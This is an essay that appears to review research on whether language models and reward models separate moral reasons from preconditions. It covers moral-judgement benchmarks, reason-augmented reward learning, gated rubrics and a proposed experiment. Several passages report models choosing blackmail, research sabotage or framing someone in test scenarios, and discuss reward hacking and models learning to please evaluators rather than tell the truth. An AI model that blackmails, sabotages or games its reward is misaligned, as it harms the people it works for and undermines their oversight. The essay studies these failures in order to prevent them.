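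In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 13 models. They collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. They then used other language models to sort the justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. The justifications were at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of responses, whereas about half of adults reason mostly at stage 4, appealing to social rules.

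The models' choices generally fitted their justifications, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models repeatedly gave a high-stage justification for a choice that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4, a pattern they call *moral decoupling*. The gap between justification and choice was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

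A mismatch of this kind doesn't show that the stated reason had no influence. Kohlberg's stages classify justifications, and people can defend the same choice at several stages. In his best-known dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, someone might favour stealing because a husband is expected to look after his wife or because life matters more than property. The stages also don't distinguish reasons from preconditions. A model could justify keeping an extorted promise by appealing to a universal duty of fidelity, and its answer could be scored at a high stage even though the argument is bad.

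A more direct way to test whether a fact affects a model's verdict is to change the fact. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) did this with GPT-4 in ten scenarios. GPT-4 rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to a goal than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable. Whether someone caused the harm or merely let it happen did not affect its permissibility ratings. The model is old, but the method shows which facts influenced its verdicts without relying on its explanations. Finding a precondition would also require checking whether changing one fact alters the effect of another.

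Lazar also describes *Incoherent Values*, a study he did with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, in which models could give an ordering that their choices didn't seem to follow reliably. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differ in how much of some good or bad feature they contain. When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a version more often as it gets better, but the best models scored only 70% to 80% on this test. Some of the apparent failures may be noise, since each win rate came from 20 comparisons and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

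### Do verdicts change when a precondition does?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test verdicts in agents that have to act. They set four conditions that any coherent way of choosing should meet, whatever values it serves:

- *Stability*: rewording a situation shouldn't change the choice.
- *Monotonicity*: as one relevant quantity increases, such as the amount of harm, the agent may change its choice at some point but shouldn't go back and forth.
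- *Decisiveness*: the agent should make the same choice when it faces the same situation again.
- *Pareto viability*: the agent shouldn't choose an option if everyone affected prefers another one and the relevant authorities permit it.

They tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs, with 10,500 trials for each model. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but it has instructions to wait for a manager's approval. In another, the agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a direct question about data policies, but the agent has instructions to link to the policy instead of answering.

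No model was coherent across all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. With the level of harm, price or sensitivity held fixed, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. The choices were deliberately difficult, with both options defensible, so models may be less erratic in easy cases. Still, the results show that a model's fluent account of the relevant considerations is poor evidence that it will consistently act on them.

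*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that every model gave relevant answers when questioned critically about its verdicts, and that models tended to qualify their positions instead of abandoning them. But the same models failed to meet the conditions set by Libert and colleagues. Haas and colleagues treat answering adversarial questions with relevant considerations as a sign of competence, but a model that can defend whichever verdict it gives would also pass that test.

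The changes in the fourth condition resemble switching preconditions on and off. In one version of the chemical leak, a manager gives permission to intervene, which removes the reason to wait. In another, new information shows that there is no need to intervene immediately. The leak might still be dangerous, but the danger no longer gives the agent a reason to enter the code at once.

A gated agent would then wait however much harm the leak threatened. An additive agent would subtract a fixed amount for the lack of urgency, so it might wait when the leak was small but intervene when the leak threatened a school. Libert and colleagues ran these versions at all five levels of harm, so their data could show this pattern. But they pooled the results because they expected the level of harm to make no difference in these versions, and an additive agent can get the same pooled score as one that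 is merely unreliable.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for reasons in a model's internal activity, which matters because written explanations can be misleading. Kasat and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent what caused its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this finding to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

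One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a fact from the model's internal activity. If a probe can tell free promises from extorted ones, the model represents the difference but might not use it in its verdicts. A stronger test is to alter the activity and see whether the verdict changes. Kasat and colleagues report that Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) did this with *ablation*, which means switching off parts of a network. They identified groups of neurons that specialise in different moral foundations, broad themes such as harm and fairness.

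A result like this can show that a theme has a causal influence, which a written justification alone cannot, but it doesn't show whether the theme acts as a reason or a precondition. Suppose researchers found the activity that represents duress and switched it off while a model scored an extorted promise to rake. The score for raking would rise in both the gated and the additive model from the first section, so the rise would show only that the model uses information about duress.

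The size of the rise would be more informative. In the gated model, switching off duress would add 5 points for a solemn promise and 0.5 for a trivial one, because it would restore whatever the promise was worth. In the additive model, it would add 2 points in both cases. Researchers could make the same comparison by rewriting the story to remove the duress, but altering the internal activity would also help show whether a single representation of duress affects many kinds of promise or the model has learned the effect separately for each kind.

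## Does teaching a model the reasons make it more reliable?

People who prefer one of two responses can usually say why, so developers could train a value model on the explanation as well as the choice. This should help most when a reason and an irrelevant feature always occur together. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the effects of two perfectly correlated features can't be separated using choices alone. But a model that improves after training on explanations may have improved just because it had more information, rather than because it gave each fact its proper role. The most useful experiments therefore give the same explanations to two models that use them differently.

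### A preference with a reason attached

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran this kind of experiment with simulated robots. Their method, ReCouPLe, learns from pairs of recordings of a robot. Each pair comes with a choice and a short reason for it, such as "the cube is larger". The method works as follows:

1. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the description of the task into a vector (a list of numbers) θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A second network, which training does change, turns each recording into a vector φ. The recording's score is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
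2. The method treats ψ as an axis and splits φ into a part along it, φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥. The score then splits into two parts as well, r∥ and r⊥.
3. Training fits the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the part along the reason has to explain the choice.
4. A penalty of (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² discourages the remainder from differing between the two recordings. A looser version of the method only encourages the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥.

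(Another penalty stops r∥ from taking over the whole score.)

Suppose a recording with a large red cube scores 3 along the reason and 2 on the remainder, and one with a small blue cube scores 1 and 0. The large cube has the higher total, 5 to 1. But if the remainder depends on colour, a large blue cube would score 3 + 0 and a small red one 1 + 2, so their totals would be equal. The penalty in step 4 pushes the model to remove the gap between the remainders, and the large cube then scores 2 points higher whatever its colour.

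In the main test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The researchers then swapped the colours. They compared ReCouPLe with models that received no reasons and with a model called RFP, which received the same reasons but didn't split the score. RFP just had to give the preferred recording a higher value for the reason as well as a higher score overall. These are the accuracies on held-out pairs:

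| Model | Picking, same colours | Picking, swapped | Placing, same colours | Placing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 98.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 95.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, RFP | 94.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (looser) | 96.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 80.7% |

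All the models did well on familiar colours, but only the strict version of ReCouPLe did well when the colours were swapped. Its advantage seems to have come from the rule that nothing except the stated reason could explain the choice. When the researchers removed the penalty on the remainder, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the baselines. Extra information can't explain the advantage, because RFP had the same reasons and gained almost nothing from them. The reasons contained little information anyway, since every pair had the same one and the task description already mentioned the larger cube.

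The size of the advantage varied a lot. When the researchers trained on four tasks, the strict version averaged 87.8% on swapped colours, and the model without reasons averaged 86.4%. When the models worked from camera images of the four tasks, the model without reasons averaged 70.5%, RFP 88.9% and the strict version 98.5%. In that experiment, adding reasons accounted for most of the improvement, and the split added about ten points.

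Hwang and colleagues claim gains of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy. The picking task fits that figure, since 82% is about 1.5 times 54%, but the 54% comes from a model trained on one task without reasons. The gain over RFP is about 1.3 times.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the rewards transfer to a new task. The models learned from three tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall and lifting it past a wall) and then judged recordings of a robot lifting the puck with no wall. The strict version scored 66.3% and the looser one 62.7%, compared with 55.3% for RFP and 54.7% without reasons. The test had only 100 pairs, so chance could easily move each figure by five points. They also report up to twice the performance when robots used the learned rewards to train on new tasks, but they show the success rates only in charts.

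A method like this could need little extra labelling. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the strict version still scored 78.3% on picking with swapped colours. But a program supplied all the choices and reasons, and people's explanations would be less consistent.

The experiments taught reasons but not preconditions. The cube's size counts in favour of a recording and its colour is irrelevant, but neither affects whether another fact counts as a reason, the way duress affects whether a promise does. If people explained their choices by saying "because he promised", the part of the score along that reason would have to predict when a promise matters. The network could learn to ignore extorted promises in that part of the score, but only if the training data included some.

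### Judges trained on people's explanations

Developers can also directly train the rationales of reward models like those Lai and colleagues studied. A correct verdict is only weak evidence that the rationale behind it is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by invalid reasoning, but often choose the better of two responses and justify the choice badly. A model is more likely to be right by chance in a comparison, which has only one wrong answer, than on a mathematics problem, which has many.

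Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asks for advertisements for Tips, with a limit of 100. An expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons included B's emoji and the claim in B's heading to be under 100 characters. It gave none of the expert's four points, while the larger model o3 gave three.

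The researchers then trained two versions of a judge. They rewarded one only for correct verdicts. For the other, they multiplied a score for the verdict (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the expert's, so it earned nothing unless the verdict was correct and at least one reason matched. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

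During training, the two versions earned almost identical rewards for their verdicts, but they performed differently on new tests:

| Test of the larger judge | Verdicts only | Verdicts × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (subtle differences between responses) | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench (difficult knowledge and reasoning) | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Creative writing by a language model trained with the judge | 62.0% | 69.1% |
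| Hard prompts, same language model | 19.1% | 21.2% |

The ranges of uncertainty for the last row overlap, but the gain in creative writing is clearer. Judges with similar verdicts in training differed on unfamiliar cases and when a language model maximised their scores, roughly as the structural view predicts. But the second judge's training, unlike the first's, also used experts' explanations, and Wang and colleagues had no equivalent of RFP. So the extra information might explain the whole improvement. Training a third judge on the *sum* of the two scores would show how much the multiplication contributes, because that judge would have the same information as the second.

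Rewarding only verdicts also made the judge's explanations worse. The share of experts' points that it mentioned fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding reasons raised the share of experts' points to 37.2%, but on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, that share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. The judge may have learned more about what this group of experts tends to mention than about giving good reasons in general.

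The training didn't teach the judge to separate reasons from preconditions either. The score for reasons depends on whether the judge's points match the expert's and how early they come in its list. As with the rubrics in *MoReBench*, a judge could get full credit for presenting a precondition as a second reason.

### Explaining the principle or showing the behaviour

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for chatbots that choose actions. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

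The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI model refusing to do something unethical in a similar situation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then instructed the model to think carefully about matters such as honesty and established rules, generated new examples, and removed the instruction before training. The model still refused in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

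Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the comparison held verdicts constant better than most studies do. But a refusal with an explanation contains more information than one without, and the instruction may also have changed the responses in other ways. The experiment therefore shows that explanations helped, but not that they gave the model a different structure.

The researchers also tried choosing training examples with the company's preference model, a reward model used to train chatbots. This worked even less well than using the plain refusals. They suspect that the preference model's scores were a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, this is a practical example of a value model failing on an unfamiliar kind of case.

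In the best set of examples, which looked much less like the test, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples reduced misbehaviour to roughly 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of the AI refusing temptations. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

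In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Models that read explanations of their intended values before learning specific behaviours followed those values better, including in new situations. The case for extra information is even stronger here, because the texts describe values that examples of behaviour might not reveal.

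Some of the explanations do seem to mention preconditions. After the advice training, a model in one of the blackmail scenarios accepted its shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process. Their authority is plausibly a precondition of the model's reason to comply. We could check whether the model treats it as one by having someone with no authority order the shutdown.

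These results also concern a chatbot's own choices, and they come from a company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, but they don't claim that the earlier training would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

### Rubrics in which one failure cancels other points

Developers can build a precondition into a score. In rubric-based training, a language model checks a response against a list of criteria, and a formula turns the results into a reward. But the default formula is still a sum or average, weighted if some criteria matter more, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). A response can therefore make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria, much as a solemn enough promise outweighs duress in the additive model.

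*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when developers change only the formula. The researchers trained a small language model to give medical advice and had another language model score its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

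| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the response | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

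Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When told "My baby has a fever", the resulting model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped appropriateness, which was 27.1.

Grouping changes how much each criterion adds to the score. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth one point each. When the points are simply summed, meeting the third criterion adds one point whether or not the response meets the other two. With grouping, it adds three points if the response meets the other two and nothing otherwise.

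The wording of the criteria stayed the same, so the improvement from 26.0 to 34.9 is good evidence that the way a reward combines facts matters, apart from the information it contains. It is weaker evidence for explicit gates, because a single overall score and partial credit each did just as well. The language model that gave the overall score may have combined the criteria sensibly without a formula.

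Grouping also didn't fully work as a gate. When the researchers deleted the most important recommendation from an answer, the grouped reward fell by only 0.8 points and the sum by 0.9. Grouping mainly stopped the model from earning points by naming relevant things without analysing them, which added 7.3 points under the sum. Every version in the table left the model's answers less appropriate than before training, partly because the rewards still gave points for extra material. Summing isn't always harmful, though, since training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks.

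A group whose criteria must all hold treats them symmetrically, so it doesn't distinguish the reason from the precondition. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, come closer to Dancy's distinction by marking which criteria depend on which others. For example, a response should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a warning about medical uncertainty should apply mainly if the response gives medical advice.

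Their method, GEAR, uses a soft gate. If *p* is the probability that a response meets a criterion, judged on its own, and *q* is the probability that the criterion it depends on holds, the adjusted probability is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where λ is the share of the credit that remains when the condition fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies at all. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for using evidence, *q* is 0.5 for having the facts right, and λ is 0.2. The adjusted probability is 0.54. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a hard gate would use either 0.9 or 0, depending on which way it decided about the facts.

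They trained two language models with each method. These are the average scores on three benchmarks covering health, writing and law:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gate (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to unreliable judgements, since one mistake about a prerequisite can remove deserved credit. GEAR needs labels for the dependencies, but hard gates rely on dependencies too, so the added information alone probably doesn't explain GEAR's advantage. This is the most direct evidence here that marking preconditions helps, provided the model doesn't apply them too rigidly.

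Neither rubric study started with two rewards that agree equally often with people about which of two whole answers is better. The sum might therefore have been a less accurate value model from the start. If so, a defender of the deflationary view could attribute the gains to a closer match with human judgements.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule to train a model that answers questions about images. If a response failed one essential criterion, or only partly met two, its whole reward was zero. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward that only checked final answers. But the rubrics also rewarded intermediate steps and checked them in a new way, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the stricter rule. Meeting an essential criterion, such as giving a correct answer,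 also earns points, which makes it a reason as well as a precondition for the other points.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, contains a purer precondition. In one task, an AI agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. The score is zero if the tool would collide with something, and otherwise depends only on how closely the finished shape matches the intended one, so avoiding a collision earns nothing by itself. The designers knew this precondition in advance and could check it in a simulation, but few moral preconditions are so easy to check.

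Gates can also leave a model with too little to learn from. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, rejects a rule that sets a score to zero when any critical part fails, because an agent that adds the right shape in the wrong place has still made progress. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses compared in training had the same reward for every response, so the model could not learn from those sets which response was better.

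Partial credit solves that problem but can bring back a version of the additive model's mistake. Suppose a value model gave an extorted promise 20% of its normal force. A solemn promise worth 5 points would still add 1 point, and the model would give a 73% probability that people prefer raking, instead of the correct 50%. At 60% of normal force, the probability would be 95%, the same as in the additive model.

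## What experiment would settle the dispute?

Gates improved some of the rubric-based rewards, but those studies didn't start with rewards that matched human judgements equally well. A decisive experiment would compare value models that are equally accurate on ordinary verdicts and take equal resources to train, but differ in whether they were taught about preconditions. No published study seems to have done all of this, though researchers have done several parts of it.

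### Three models, one budget

Researchers could train three value models from the same language model, using stories about promises, consent, rules and other reasons that have preconditions. The *plain model* learns only from verdicts within a context. For example, people read that a man has promised to rake and say whether he should. The *cross-context model* learns from the same kind of verdicts and from comparisons between contexts, such as between keeping a promise and never having made one.

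The *taught model* learns from verdicts within a context and from role labels, which might mark the promise as a reason and the absence of threats as only a precondition. A variant could have a built-in gate instead of labels. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) describes a similar design, in which one network predicts which features matter in the current context and a second must rely only on those features to make its prediction.

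All three training sets would include ordinary promises that someone extorted, but no solemn or trivial ones. For consent and rules, they would cover both weak and strong reasons. The models could then learn that a missing precondition cancels a reason however strong it is, and the researchers could see whether the models apply this to promises.

Each model should get the same amount of people's time. Suppose that is 1,000 hours, and that a verdict within a context takes one minute, a comparison across contexts a minute and a half, and a role label two minutes. If each model gets 40,000 within-context verdicts, the remaining time would be enough for 20,000 more verdicts for the plain model, about 13,300 comparisons for the cross-context model, or 10,000 role labels for the taught model. These times are invented, and researchers would need to measure the real ones. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*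 (2024) took a step towards this by asking people how much effort it took to compare mushrooms, compare their features or describe their preferences in words.

The models must also be equally accurate on held-out ordinary verdicts, which conflicts with spending the same amount on each. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that a reward model usually learns more per label from comparisons across prompts, so the cross-context model might be more accurate for the same spending. Stopping its training early would lower its accuracy but could bias the result, because *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that partly trained reward models can be better than fully trained ones at training a language model. It would be safer to train each kind of model on several budgets, then compare models that cost the same and, separately, models that are equally accurate.

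### Four tests

The first test uses strong reasons whose preconditions fail, such as a solemn promise that the neighbour extorted. In the second, the precondition holds but there is no reason. A story might mention that nobody has threatened the man and that he is able to rake, although he never promised to. If the model treats the absence of threats as a small reason to rake, mentioning that absence will raise its score for raking.

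In the third case, the agent can create the precondition. The model scores a plan to make and keep ten promises that have no downside, and people say whether the agent has any reason to adopt the plan.

The fourth test increases optimisation pressure. A language model writes 1,000 answers to each of 200 requests, and each value model selects the answer it scores highest from 1, 10, 100 and all 1,000. Suppose the neighbour asks how to make sure her leaves get raked. One answer might suggest threatening the man until he swears a solemn oath. The gated model gives the extorted oath 0 points, but the additive model gives it 5 − 2 = 3, so the additive model may choose this answer unless it penalises the threat heavily enough.

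If one answer in 100 exploits a flaw like this, the chance that the candidates include at least one such answer is 1% for a single answer, 10% for ten answers, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000. A model could therefore look safe when it chooses from ten answers and fail badly when it chooses from 1,000.

People who did not label the training data should judge all the test cases. Another reward model would be much cheaper, but it might also score a solemn enough oath as outweighing duress, and would then approve the mistake the experiment is meant to detect. People wouldn't need to read all 200,000 answers, only the chosen ones and the random answers they are compared with. With 200 requests, three models and three sizes of search, there would be at most 1,800 choices to compare with a random answer to the same request, or 9,000 judgements if five people make each comparison. Chance could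 still shift a model's win rate by about seven percentage points, so detecting a small difference would take more requests.

The views make different predictions if the deflationary view requires models to match people across contexts as well as on familiar cases:

| Test | Deflationary view | Structural view, if structure must be taught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reason, failed precondition | The cross-context model does as well as the taught one | The taught model does better |
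| Precondition without a reason | The cross-context model does as well as the taught one | Only the taught model reliably gives the precondition no credit |
| Agent can create the precondition | The cross-context model does well without role labels | The taught model does well if its labels cover creating preconditions |
| Best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | The cross-context and taught models stay level | The cross-context model falls behind as the search grows |

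The third row is awkward for the structural view because role labels can mark duress as cancelling a promise without indicating whether making and keeping a promise is better than making none. A model taught with these labels could therefore have a perfect gate and still reward an agent for making promises. The comparisons across contexts directly address whether a kept promise is better than none.

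### How to read the results

If the cross-context model did as well as the taught model on all four tests, that would be strong evidence that developers can rely on a broader set of verdicts without teaching anything about roles. If it did well on the first three tests but its mistakes returned as the search grew, the structural view would gain support, particularly if the taught model's choices remained good. If both models got worse at the same rate, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as too few examples or a bias toward long answers.

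A third possibility is that the cross-context model does well because it has learned a gate by itself, which would mean that functional structure can be learned without teaching. To test whether the model *needs* that structure, the researchers could train 20 copies with different random starting weights. Suppose that all 20 are equally accurate on ordinary verdicts, but 12 learn to give an extorted promise no weight, however solemn it is, and eight learn to subtract a fixed amount for duress. If the 12 still choose well from 1,000 answers and the eight don't, functional structure is probably the reason. Switching off the gate in the 12 should then make them choose badly too.

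The plain model might also do as well as the others. That would be the best result for the deflationary view, since even the extra comparisons would have been unnecessary.

### The parts that researchers have already run

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports the closest comparison between a plain and a cross-context model. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between answers to the same prompt or between answers to randomly chosen prompts, and used each model to pick the best of many answers. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better choices on two datasets with six language models.

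Most of this gain seems to come from easier labelling. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make more mistakes comparing them. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%. When they paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, there was much less need for comparisons across prompts. The advantage may therefore be small for stories about promises, where keeping a promise and breaking it are already very different.

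Their labels also came from another reward model. Reward models are usually trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If this one was, the differences between its scores for different prompts were partly arbitrary. The study can't show whether people's comparisons across contexts would stop a model from rewarding unnecessary promises.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that human comparisons could in principle determine which behaviour is best. It considers people who compare complete histories of what an agent did and choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their choice probabilities determine the difference in total score between any two histories. This leaves only one unknown constant in the totals, which is the same for every history and so can't change which behaviour is best. Comparisons only between responses to the same prompt leave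 a separate unknown constant for each prompt. The proof also assumes unlimited data and people who see everything that happened.

For the taught model, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ran the nearest experiment in *Context Matters*. A robot should keep its distance from a hot stove, but distance makes no difference when the stove is off, so heat works much like a precondition. They asked in which of two situations the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, instead of asking only which situation is better overall. The answer could be "equally", for example if the stove was off in both. They used these answers to learn an adjusted version of each feature, and then learned a reward from the adjusted features.

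With simulated users, this method was up to 15% more accurate than models trained only on overall preferences when both had only five to ten comparisons for learning a new reward. Both approaches used the same number of earlier questions, either 100 or 300, so extra labels don't explain the advantage. But the questions contained different information, and in the smaller experiment the researchers assumed that people could say which feature depended on context.

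The method also failed to keep the adjusted feature constant when the stove was off, so the model still ranked some distances above others. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling that missed important situations. Even a model with a separate component for context can therefore give weight to a reason whose precondition has failed.

Several studies have measured optimisation pressure, but they don't agree on whether a better score on a fixed test predicts better choices:

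- The strong link that *RewardBench 2* found between benchmark scores and best-of-*n* results, a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, fits the deflationary view. But the models chose from only 16 answers, which is a fairly weak search.
- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared an ordinary reward model with more structured ones on searches of up to 405 answers. Every model's own scores rose as the search grew. The ordinary model gave its choices the highest scores, but the model acting as judge rated them lowest. This fits the structural view, although the added structure had nothing to do with preconditions.
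- *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that reward models that reason before answering did better on fixed tests than models that only answer, but that this advantage usually reversed when the researchers trained language models with them. A taught model that wins the first three tests might therefore lose the fourth.

Aouad and colleagues went furthest, with 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, but they used a large reward model to judge the answers and left tests with human preferences to future work. None of these studies compared a cross-context model with a taught one, or used people to judge how well a model handles preconditions under pressure.

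### What could mislead the researchers

The taught model could do better just because its role labels contain extra information. To check this, researchers could train a fourth model to predict the same labels without requiring it to use them in its scores, much like the control that Hwang and colleagues used for reasons. If the fourth model did as well as the taught one, the structure would not explain the taught model's advantage.

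The taught model could also lose for reasons that have little to do with preconditions. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on written rationales sometimes makes language models more reliable and sometimes makes them worse at the task. Testing a version with labels and a version with a built-in gate would show whether a poor result came from the structure itself or from one way of teaching it.

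People may also disagree about roles. In a study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 12 people taught a robot how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect its distance from a person and from the stove. Six people wanted roughly the same pattern for sharpness, and the other six described five different ones. For heat, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. These are preferences about robots, not judgements about reasons, but averaging such varied answers could produce a pattern that few people hold.

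Asking people what would follow if a fact changed would probably work better than asking them whether the fact is an "enabler". For example, they could say whether the promise would give the man any reason to rake if the neighbour had threatened him. The researchers should report how often people agree, and test the models separately on cases where most people agree. Using only those cases would avoid the disagreement by leaving out the difficult part of morality.

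Verdicts are least reliable on strange cases, such as some of Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios, and a search through 1,000 answers tends to find strange cases. Two separate groups should therefore judge every chosen answer. If the groups agree only 60% of the time on the answers chosen from 1,000, a model's low score is weak evidence about its structure. The researchers could also compare quick verdicts with verdicts from people who have time to discuss the case.

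### Looking for a gate inside the model

Finding a gate in the cross-context model is harder than finding information about duress, because a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring what changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions from the model's activity, since removing that many directions might affect the output whatever they encode.

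*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features that a probe of a language model relied on into those that also influenced the model's output and those that didn't. Switching off the shared features changed the output much more often than switching off the same number of probe-only or random features. A probe for duress could likewise rely on features that have no effect on the score for raking.

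In a more ambitious method, researchers try to match a network's internal steps to those of a simple algorithm, such as "check for duress, then count the promise". They learn a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, then copy part of the activity from one case to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm that does the same task.

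In their experiments, complicated maps matched the chosen algorithm perfectly even in language models that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. These models had random weights and had learned nothing. The same method could falsely find a gate in an untrained value model, or in an additive one.

Simple linear maps largely avoid this problem, but only by assuming that the network stores information in a simple form, so they could miss a gate stored in a more complicated one. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their proof doesn't guarantee a map will work on new inputs. The researchers could therefore learn a map from stories about consent and rules, test it on promises, and repeat the procedure with an untrained network. A gate that appears only in the trained network, also works on promises, and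 whose removal makes the model fail would be much better evidence than a successful probe.

### What passing the tests would certify

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 test cases. The researchers can then be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of the same kind is below about 0.3%. But at an error rate of 0.3%, a search through 1,000 similar cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The test would have to be much larger than the search to rule out failures that the search can find, and it would still provide little evidence about cases of a different kind.

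A related point about training comes from an impossibility result by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about how developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things they can't check. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. Those two answers differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

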